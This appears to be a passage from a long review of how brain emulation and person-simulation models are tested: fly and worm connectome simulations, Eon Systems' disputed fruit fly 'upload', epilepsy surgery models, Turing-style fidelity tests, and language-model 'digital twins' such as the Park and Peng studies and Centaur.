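A new film may not produce new patterns of brain activity. Researchers could check this by comparing the activity recorded during the film with all the activity in the training data. If the patterns are similar, a good score shows that the model can match new pictures to familiar responses, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform if the brain entered an unfamiliar state.

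TRIBE v2 couldn't represent most unfamiliar states. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that models of this type don't explain how receptors or the balance between excitation and inhibition produce the activity they predict. Once adjusted to a person, TRIBE v2 would predict the same response to a film whether that person was awake or heavily sedated, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two. The mouse model receives pupil size and running speed, but it has learned only how these relate to brain activity in healthy mice. If eye drops widened a mouse's pupils, the model would probably predict the brain activity of a more alert mouse.

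D'Ascoli and colleagues note as a further limit that their model treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't produce behaviour. As in the single-neuron tests, the model's predictions don't affect its later input, whereas in a conversation its errors would change the other person's replies.

Researchers could make these tests more relevant to emulation by testing models on new brain states instead of new stimuli. They could fit a model to scans of rested volunteers watching films, then scan the same people watching the same films after a night without sleep or under a light sedative. The films would be identical, so any extra error would come from the change in the brain. Researchers would need to show each film more than once in both states, because a tired brain may also respond less consistently, which would lower the noise ceiling. Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to judge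 models on behaviour in a body and on responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on predicted activity.

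## Wiring-based and personalised models tested by intervention

The film and picture experiments changed what a brain received but not the brain itself. In an intervention test, researchers stimulate, silence or remove part of a living brain, make the same change in a model, and compare the results. This is a harder test because it forces the brain into states it doesn't enter by itself. If two neurons always fire together, a model that treats them as one neuron will fit every recording of the undisturbed brain, but it can't predict what one will do when the other is silenced.

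Interventions also help to separate causation from correlation. Suppose a hidden neuron adds the same amount, U, to the activity of neurons X and Y, and X also acts on Y with a strength of 0.2, so X = U and Y = U + 0.2X. In recordings alone, Y rises by 1.2 for each unit of X, six times the true effect. If a laser now adds random pulses to X, Y rises on average by only 0.2 for each unit the pulses add. The pulses are unrelated to the hidden neuron's activity, so the method works even if nobody knows that neuron exists. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using stimulation in this way to map how strongly the neurons in a fly's brain affect each other, using the connectome to choose which connections to test.

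### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain and tested the model against living flies. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and g_i is its input. The voltage responds over about 20 milliseconds (T), and the input fades over 5 milliseconds (τ). When neuron j fires, g_i changes 1.8 milliseconds later. It rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse from j to i if j is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if j is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts and then resets. One spike through one synapse therefore raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts,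 so a resting neuron needs spikes through about 160 synapses at nearly the same moment to fire.

The researchers adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the mouthpart that a hungry fly extends towards food. The other numbers came from the connectome, earlier measurements, and software that uses electron microscope images to predict which transmitter a neuron releases.

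This very simple model leaves out the neurons' shapes, their direct electrical connections, neuromodulation, hunger and learning. Its neurons also don't fire without input.

The researchers activated or silenced neurons in the simulation, then did the same in flies using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light.

| Intervention | Prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Activate each of 106 cell types | 11 would lift the proboscis and 95 would not | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the 95 |
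| Silence six cell types that seemed necessary for responding to water | Fewer flies would extend the proboscis | Correct for five |
| Silence five that seemed unnecessary | No change | Correct for four |
| Activate "Ir94e" taste neurons while the fly tastes sugar | They would suppress the response to weak sugar but not strong sugar | Correct |
| Activate two groups of touch neurons in the antennae | Only one group would strongly activate a particular grooming neuron | Correct |

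The Ir94e result is especially good evidence because earlier work had linked these neurons to attraction to low salt levels, and nobody had described their effect on the proboscis. The antenna result is also impressive because both groups have many synapses onto the grooming neuron (103 and 78), so someone counting only direct connections would probably have expected both to activate it.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. That figure is high partly because many cell types have no effect on the proboscis. In the test of 106 types, a model that always predicted no response would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the fly model. More usefully, the fly model identified 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect. Excluding this test, 84% of the predictions agreed with experiments.

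The wiring was important. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the strengths were real. The exact value of the adjustable number mattered less, because accuracy was 88% when they raised it by 30% and 85% when they lowered it by 30%. Some predictions depended on an uncertain assumption. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which can excite or inhibit other neurons in flies, and the model treats it as always inhibitory. When the researchers made it excitatory, Ir94e and bitter-sensing neurons no longer suppressed feeding.

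The model's mistakes have plausible explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which excites MN9. If the second neuron is normally active in flies, silencing it allows the third to excite MN9. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea matters for feeding. When researchers disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea therefore probably signals through neuropeptides, which the model lacks.

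These explanations suggest that the model will be least reliable when background activity or neuropeptides change, as they probably do when a fly is hungry, frightened or ready to mate. The model is also a better guide to whether a neuron responds than to how strongly it responds. Shiu and colleagues say its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

### Training on a task instead of recordings

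A modeller can also choose a neuron's unknown properties by requiring the whole circuit to do its job. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The voltage V_i of each neuron follows

τ_i dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j s α n_ij max(0, V_j) + R_i + E_i

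where n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j, s is +1 or −1 for excitation or inhibition, α is the strength of one synapse, R_i is the resting voltage and E_i is any input from the eye. The connectome supplies the synapse counts. Neurons of the same type share a time constant τ and a resting voltage, and connections between the same two types share an α. This leaves 734 unknown numbers for about 1.5 million connections.

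The researchers set these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best networks with results from 26 published studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond more to light appearing and others to light disappearing. The median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types where it was known, and the best network was correct for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons detect moving edges. They made some errors, such as predicting the wrong response to a small flash in a neuron called Tm4.

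Both the wiring and the task were necessary. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted light-or-dark preferences well but direction preferences poorly. Trained networks given only information about which cell types connect to each other also did badly.

The 50 networks also show degeneracy. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. Some networks got this right, others made the neuron respond to downward motion, and others gave it no preferred direction. Their average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the networks that had the direction backwards had less than half a percent more error than those that had it right. One measurement of this neuron was enough to rule them out, and it also settled the responses of two cell types that feed into the neuron.

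Lappalainen and colleagues tested their model against responses to flashes and moving edges, not against interventions. But every neuron in the circuit has a counterpart in the model, so an experimenter could silence both and compare the effects. The mouse model with a shared core doesn't allow such a test.

The method requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. That was easy here, since neuroscientists have studied motion detection in flies for decades. It would be much harder for most of the human cortex, and Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped that builders could manage without this knowledge.

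The wiring also constrains some circuits more than others. In simulations similar to the tests with teacher and student networks, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict the activity of a known artificial network from its connections and its task. Without the connection strengths, the typical correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Even noisy estimates of the strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. The result for sparse networks is encouraging because real brains are sparsely connected.

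### How signals travel through a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to predict from its wiring, because it has few neurons and researchers have had its connectome since the 1980s. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded over the next 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical standard, 1,310 pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning a signal reliably passed from one to the other by some route.

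They then simulated the same stimulations in a model based on the connectome, and the results agreed poorly with the real responses. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but the R² for response size was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate than the model. Many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and some pairs responded strongly although the model predicted almost no response.

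The connectome doesn't reliably show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, or how strong it is, so Randi and colleagues next fitted the sign and strength of the model's existing connections. This improved the agreement, but it was still poor. Some signals must therefore have travelled by routes that aren't in the connectome.

One such route is the release of neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't release these signals normally. They found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. A neuron called RID, which has few synapses onto other neurons, activated several neurons in ordinary worms that responded weakly or not at all in the mutants. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust a circuit. But the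 model also predicted the mutants poorly, so its omission of neuropeptides explains only part of its failure.

The rest may not all be due to the connectome. The model relies on simplified assumptions about timing and how neurons respond. The same stimulation also produced different responses on different occasions, so no model could have predicted them all. The worms were also immobilised, and they carried so many added genes that they crawled at no more than a fifth of normal speed when free to move.

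The worm results differ from the fly results partly because the researchers asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues studied two circuits with well-known inputs and outputs, and mostly needed to predict whether a response would occur. Randi and colleagues tested nearly every pair of neurons they could reach and compared the sizes of the responses. A fly model could do very well on the first kind of test and still fail the second. Neuropeptides may also matter more in a worm because they have such a short distance to travel. An emulation of a person would need to pass the second, harder kind of test, since its behaviour would depend on far more than a few strong routes from the senses to the muscles.

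Randi and colleagues also used the measured responses as a model. This model predicted which neurons are active together in undisturbed worms better than the connectome did, even though those worms lacked the light-sensitive proteins. Some of this success came from choosing the six neurons that gave the best results when driven in the simulation. Still, the result suggests that data from interventions can improve predictions of ordinary activity.

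Later models have tried to combine the wiring with recordings. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data*, from 2024, describes a model that predicts each neuron's activity from the earlier activity of the neurons that connect to it. The researchers switched on a simulated neuron at five moments in a real recording and subtracted the model's activity when they held that neuron at zero. The model's predictions can therefore depend on what the worm's brain was already doing, which might account for some of the variation that Randi and colleagues saw. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from 2025, covers a core group of neurons that control crawling. Its creators stimulated these neurons one by one in the model and compared the results with the same part of the worm atlas, which is the right kind of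 test but covers only a small part of the animal.

### The fruit fly "upload"

In early March 2026, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly walking around a sandpit, grooming itself and eating, next to a display of flickering neurons. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that a complete emulation of the fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, was producing several behaviours in a simulated body. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the posts.

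The company then published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the project as an integration of existing models. The brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu himself now works for Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a fly. The two exchanged information every 15 milliseconds in a loop:

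1. Something happens to the virtual body, and the software activates matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands. One neuron type sets the forward speed, two others control turning, another starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
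4. Separate controllers turn each command into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, largely controls walking. Eon's model included none of the cord's about 15,000 neurons, and it used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry signals from the brain to the cord.

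Eon Systems disclosed much of this. Its staff had chosen by hand how strongly each sensation activated the brain and how strongly each output neuron affected the body. The visual activity shown in the video came from the model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and the company called it somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. The company also said that the results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

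The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body like this one can hide almost any fault in the brain. If the controllers can already produce walking, they will turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. Even a random number generator or a model of another animal's brain could appear to behave like a fly. The surroundings made faults even harder to detect, because the fly met one thing at a time and each had one obvious response. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* makes the same point with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. A program with only these rules would have produced much the same video.

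Soon afterwards, a group at the University of Washington ran a version of this test. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and called the result a "digital sphinx". The worm's connections stayed fixed, while a second network learned by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Bing Wen Brunton, one of the researchers, saying that people need to be "really careful" when interpreting this kind of work. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the fly visual model, told the magazine that any random network might make NeuroMechFly walk if connected in the same way.

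The sphinx is strong evidence that we can learn little about a brain model from seeing it walk in a virtual body. It doesn't quite reproduce Eon's method, though accounts of that method conflict. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used trial-and-error learning to join the pieces, while Eon describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's account is right, its brain model had no chance to learn the task, and a random network would probably have done worse at feeding. Shiu and colleagues had already found that shuffling the connection strengths almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9. Some of the virtual fly's choices may therefore have depended on real wiring, but the evidence for this comes from the 2024 experiments on living flies, and the video adds very little.

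Eon's replies were mixed. In a thread that The Verge describes, Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" and called the result a real uploaded animal, but he did not make clear what the figure meant. It matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study, and if that is its source, it describes a brain model without a body. He later told The Verge that he doesn't see uploading as all or nothing. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon used it. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Andregg as explaining that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body of the fly used for the connectome, and that the company plans to scan both brain and body next time. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the model is not a full copy of a fly, and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or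 an embodied model.

Other groups have since supplied some of what was missing. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a connectome, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that links the fly's brain to the rest of its body. Modellers could use it to replace at least some of the ready-made controllers with real wiring. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used better experimental controls in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They trained a network with the fly's connections to move a virtual body, and compared it with rewired and random networks. This comparison can show whether the fly's wiring is useful for learning to walk, but not whether the trained network walks the way a fly does, because training could have produced a different way of walking.

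The Carboncopies Foundation wants modellers to compare activity inside the brain model with recordings from flies, including when the fly is idle. This would immediately expose a script or a random network. Intervening on neurons would also test causes. If silencing a certain neuron makes a real fly turn left instead of right, silencing it in the virtual fly should do the same, and the body's controllers could not produce the correct turn by themselves.

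### Predicting the result of epilepsy surgery

Surgeons remove brain tissue from some people whose epilepsy doesn't respond to drugs, and doctors then check whether their seizures stop. These outcomes can be used to test models of human brains, which nobody can do by putting light-sensitive proteins in healthy people. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille have built personal models for such patients, using a method they call the Virtual Epileptic Patient.

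They first use an MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions. A second type of scan, which detects the movement of water along nerve fibres, gives an estimate of how strongly the regions are connected. Each region then gets a set of equations that can produce a seizure. In a simplified version, these are

dx_i/dt = 1 − x_i³ − 2x_i² − z_i + 3.1

dz_i/dt = (4(x_i − e_i) − z_i − K Σ_j C_ij (x_j − x_i)) / τ

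where x_i is the activity of region i, and z_i is a slower variable that starts and stops its seizures. C_ij is the strength of the connection from region j, K scales all the connections, and τ makes z change slowly. The number e_i sets how excitable the region is. A region with a value above about −2.06 has seizures by itself, while one at −2.2 does not. However, the sum over the region's neighbours, multiplied by K, has the same effect as raising e_i by a quarter of that amount. If neighbours that are having a seizure bring it to 0.6, the region behaves as if its value were −2.05, and the seizure can spread to it.

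The modellers estimate each region's excitability from seizures recorded by electrodes implanted in the patient's brain. The most excitable regions are the probable sources of the seizures. To simulate an operation, the modellers remove some regions from the model and run it again.

The model is personal in only a few respects. Its equations treat each region, which contains many millions of neurons, as a single unit, and it has no memories or habits. But it makes predictions about one individual's brain after a change that brain has never undergone, which an emulation would also have to do.

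So far the evidence is mostly retrospective. In 2022, Julia Makhalova and colleagues applied the method to the records of 53 patients. Doctors had identified 64% of the regions that the model picked out as sources, but the model picked out only 44% of the regions that the doctors had identified. A 2023 study by Huifang Wang, Jirsa and colleagues included 25 patients who had undergone surgery. Surgeons had left behind an average of 3% of the regions that the model identified as sources in patients whose seizures stopped, and 41% in those whose seizures continued.

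We would expect this if the model were right and the regions left in place were causing the remaining seizures, but also if some patients had easier cases. A patient whose seizures all begin in one small, obvious place is more likely to do well after surgery, and the surgeon's and the model's choices of where to operate are more likely to match. We can't tell these explanations apart from the records, because nobody knows what would have happened if the surgeon had also removed the other regions.

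The French randomised trial EPINOV avoids this problem. Surgical teams receive the model's results for one group of patients and plan as usual for the other, and the trial compares how well surgery works in the two groups. The 2023 study described the trial as ongoing, with 356 patients expected to take part. Better results in the first group would be good evidence that the model helps surgeons, which is the purpose it would be judged on under medical credibility rules. They would be weaker evidence that the simulated operations are accurate, since experienced surgeons can ignore a suggestion that looks wrong. The model could also be accurate but make no difference to the results if surgeons seldom changed their plans because of it.

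Even an accurate prediction about surgery would cover only a limited kind of change. The simulated operation removes tissue and leaves everything else unchanged, but a real brain keeps changing for months afterwards as the remaining connections adjust and doctors alter the patient's drugs. A model with fixed parameters might therefore predict the first week correctly but not the second year.

### Ratings of existing models

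Zanichelli and colleagues rated published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, such as wiring and cell types. No model scored highly on all ten, and some of the features were missing from every model. By the descriptions in their scale, the fly model of 2024 would do well on wiring and fairly well for its simple spiking neurons. It would get 0 for plasticity, because its connections never change, and 0 for neuromodulation. (Shiu is an author of both the fly model and the ratings.)

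The scale mostly records what a model contains, so a model could score highly for including plasticity, neuromodulation and every cell type, even if it had the wrong parameter values for all of them. Intervention tests could reveal such errors, which is a good reason to include these tests in the field's criteria, as Zanichelli and colleagues want. The tests would also help modellers set the parameters that recordings of undisturbed brains don't determine.

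One proposal is to start with worms, fish and flies, in which researchers can collect a connectome, recordings and the results of interventions from the same animal. The aim is to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply this knowledge to larger brains that nobody can record completely. The plan is sensible, but its last step is also an extrapolation. A rule that works for every neuron in a fly might fail for human neurons, which are much larger and have more elaborate branches.

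Stimulating neurons one at a time can miss errors in a model. Randi and colleagues did this, and say that future experiments should stimulate several neurons at once. Suppose two inputs each raise a neuron's voltage halfway to the level at which it fires. Stimulating either input alone produces no spike, so a model that left out both connections would correctly predict no spike in both tests. It would be wrong when both inputs were active together.

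## Behavioural tests and models of individual people

Most people who met an emulated person would judge it by what it said and did, not by its neurons. No one has an emulated person to test, but researchers have proposed tests for one. Since 2024 they have also compared thousands of real people with much cruder models of them.

### Fooling the people who knew her

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Sandberg and Bostrom briefly mention a personalised version, in which judges who know the emulated person try to tell whether responses come from her or the emulation. This version is the limiting case of their criterion that an emulation can fill a particular social role.

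A sister talking with the emulation can notice a wrong tone that a questionnaire would miss, and she can follow up an odd answer with a new question. But she might sometimes reject the real woman too, so a fair test would mix in conversations with the original. If the original died before the scan, the judges would have only old letters and memories to compare the emulation with.

Judges would often miss rare faults. If the emulation says something out of character in one conversation in a hundred, judges who hold 50 conversations have a 60% chance of never seeing it. Their knowledge of the person is also limited. The sister knows how the woman talks about their childhood, but not how she would react to an offer of copies.

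### Aunt Bubbles

The philosopher Ned Block showed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even an exhaustive test of this kind would not reveal what causes the behaviour. A judge can type only a finite number of things in an hour-long typed conversation, so programmers could in principle write down a sensible reply to every possible opening, then to every possible continuation, until the hour ends. They could keep the replies consistent by imagining what one particular person would say, and Block suggested his Aunt Bubbles. The finished machine would look up the conversation so far and print the listed reply.

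This machine would convincingly imitate Aunt Bubbles in every conversation of up to an hour, including conversations nobody has tried. But it contains nothing that corresponds to her memories or moods, and after an hour it has nothing to print. An emulation of her would keep replying, so the two would match throughout the observed range but differ immediately outside it.

Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 30 turns, the list would need at least 10^90 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real computer that passes long and varied tests must therefore produce its answers without storing them all, probably by using regularities that also hold in similar conversations. So a good performance is some evidence, but the size argument rules out only the lookup table. A language model trained on the woman's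 letters also fits on a real computer, and a judge might not be able to distinguish it from an emulation through conversation.

### Copying the weaknesses too

Linssen and Koene propose measuring fidelity by giving the original person and the emulation the same large batteries of tests and comparing their profiles of scores.

Some of the tests measure how often the neurons in the network fire, how irregular the gaps between spikes are, how strongly the neurons' activity is correlated, whether particular patterns of spikes recur, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others are standard psychological tests. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one N steps earlier. In the Stroop test, she sees the name of one colour printed in another and says the colour of the ink. Further tests cover planning, language, dexterity,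 social understanding, the skills of the person's profession and memories that only she would have. The list also includes questionnaires about mystical experiences, which simulated drugs could induce in an emulation. Such experiences would take the emulation well outside ordinary waking life, but testers could interpret the results only if the original person had taken the same drug.

An emulation should match the original person's score, even when that score is low. Linssen and Koene expect the emulation of a person with dyslexia or dyscalculia to have the same difficulty, so an emulation that read fluently when the original could not would have failed. Requiring a match makes the tests more informative, because a generally competent program is unlikely to reproduce one person's mistakes by accident. Testers could be stricter and compare individual answers, since a woman and her emulation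 might both get 70 sums out of 100 right but get different sums wrong for different reasons.

Linssen and Koene say that passing a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient. Nobody has established which tests an emulation needs, which ones overlap, or what score is close enough. Researchers also can't yet interpret most spike patterns, so it may be unclear what a mismatch in them implies. A more basic problem is that a battery only samples behaviour, and different causes can produce the same sample, as Block's machine illustrates.

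Saying that a faithful emulation must pass behavioural tests may also be too strong. If losing a body changes people's personality, a perfectly faithful emulation might fail a personality test because the original would have failed it too in that situation. Passing is necessary only for traits that the change of circumstances should not affect, and someone has to decide which traits those are.

### A two-hour interview

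So far, the models of real people that researchers have tested are language models given personal information about those people. They are simulations, not emulations, but they show how a model can score well on behavioural tests and how its score changes with the questions.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. To simulate each participant, the researchers gave a language model the full interview transcript and told it to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum of money to share.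 Two weeks later, the participants repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

The second round gave the researchers a standard of comparison, which they call normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with herself two weeks later)

On the survey, the models chose the same answer as the participants 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The normalised accuracy was therefore 0.85. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so most of the score could be achieved with little information about the individual.

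Normalised accuracy, like the scores for single neurons, allows for the original's own variability, but it doesn't identify faithful copies. Suppose a woman is asked the same yes-or-no question repeatedly and says yes 80% of the time. Her answers on two occasions match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a perfect emulation whose answers vary independently of hers would match her just as often. A program that always says yes matches her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 1.18 (0.80/0.68), higher than the perfect emulation's score of 1 because the program leaves out her uncertainty.

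The score also gives every disagreement equal weight. The woman may change her answers mostly on questions she hardly cares about, while her model gets her religion wrong. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) also points out that the study only compares recorded answers. It doesn't ask judges to interact with the models, let alone judges who know the person well, and it doesn't follow anyone over a long period.

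### Digital twins and new questions

A larger test in 2025 used questions further from the models' data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else (Toubia and Gui, 2025, *Twin-2K-500*). They gave each person's answers to a language model to make a "digital twin". They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and put the same questions to the twins.

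They used two measures, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 has an accuracy of 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The researchers calculated it across people for each of 164 outcomes and averaged the results.

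| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model 500 of a person's answers instead of 14 facts about them did not significantly change its accuracy. The answers did help the model rank people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. People's inconsistency also lowers the correlation, so even a perfect copy would have scored less than 1.

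The two measures can diverge because a model can rank people correctly without predicting their ratings accurately. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still off by one point for each person.

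This also helps explain why Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations. They calculated each person's correlation across questions. Almost everyone agrees with certain survey statements and rejects certain others, so a model with no information about a person can get most of that pattern right.

The language model does not fully explain the poor results. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program to predict participants' new answers from their 500 earlier ones. After training on up to 650 participants, its correlation with the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29, so the earlier answers apparently contained only limited information about the new ones. The twins did extrapolate, though weakly, since they had seen nobody's answers to the new questions and still achieved about the same correlation as this program did after training on 180 people.

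The twins' success on well-known experiments was misleading. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data included the classic result. A builder who validated a model only on famous experiments would therefore overestimate how well it performs on new ones.

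The twins also did not meet the requirement to copy people's weaknesses. They tended to give correct answers to factual questions that the real people got wrong, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Using other language models did not help much, and the best correlation in any version was 0.232.

### Better data and a newer model

In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. They gave it each person's interview and answers to other survey questions. It matched about 73% of people's survey answers, whereas people gave the same answers 80% of the time when asked again.

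They also checked whether the simulations resembled the individuals or just the underlying language model. Simulations given only demographic information agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61%, much as Peng and colleagues had found. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73%. A good model with rich data can therefore capture something specific to the individual.

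The model succeeded mostly on questions closely related to the data it had been given. Its survey data came from the same questionnaires as the answers it had to predict, although the researchers removed the exact questions being predicted. The interviews also stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues had asked about unfamiliar situations, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to such situations.

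The economic games are more revealing because the participants played for real money and the interview covered nothing similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29. The interviews and survey answers did not reduce the error, and they made the simulations somewhat worse at ranking people.

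Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture people's values but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This matters for any emulation built on what a person said about herself, since a new situation tends to test what people do more than what they think. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They declare these interests and say that they designed the study and did the initial analysis before the company was founded.

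### Centaur

A different approach is to train one model on the behaviour of many people in many experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this by further training Meta's language model Llama on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a written record of their session so far. It doesn't contain a model of any one person.

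Its score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigned a probability of 1 to each of those choices would score 0. The researchers compared its score with those of unmodified Llama and of models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
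| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made, and 0.58 to 56%. Centaur kept its lead in every new condition, but the conditions differ in how new they are. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but did not change the underlying choices. In the test of task structure, people chose among three options. Psych-101 had no three-option experiments of that kind, but it had some with two options and some with more than three, so the test required interpolation within the observed range more than extrapolation beyond it.

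Logical reasoning was the largest departure of the three, and its result is harder to interpret. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format, giving every answer a probability of 20% would have scored about 1.61. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but perhaps no better than assigning equal probabilities would have. Binz and colleagues also report good results in six other kinds of experiment absent from the training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

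Centaur was also run on its own output, which most of the tests described so far don't do. In a game where players repeatedly choose between two sources of reward, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the unfamiliar option about as much as they did. This is a stricter test than predicting each choice from a real person's record. But it compared groups, and a model can reproduce the mix of careful and reckless players in a group without accurately predicting what any particular player does.

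### Criticism of Centaur

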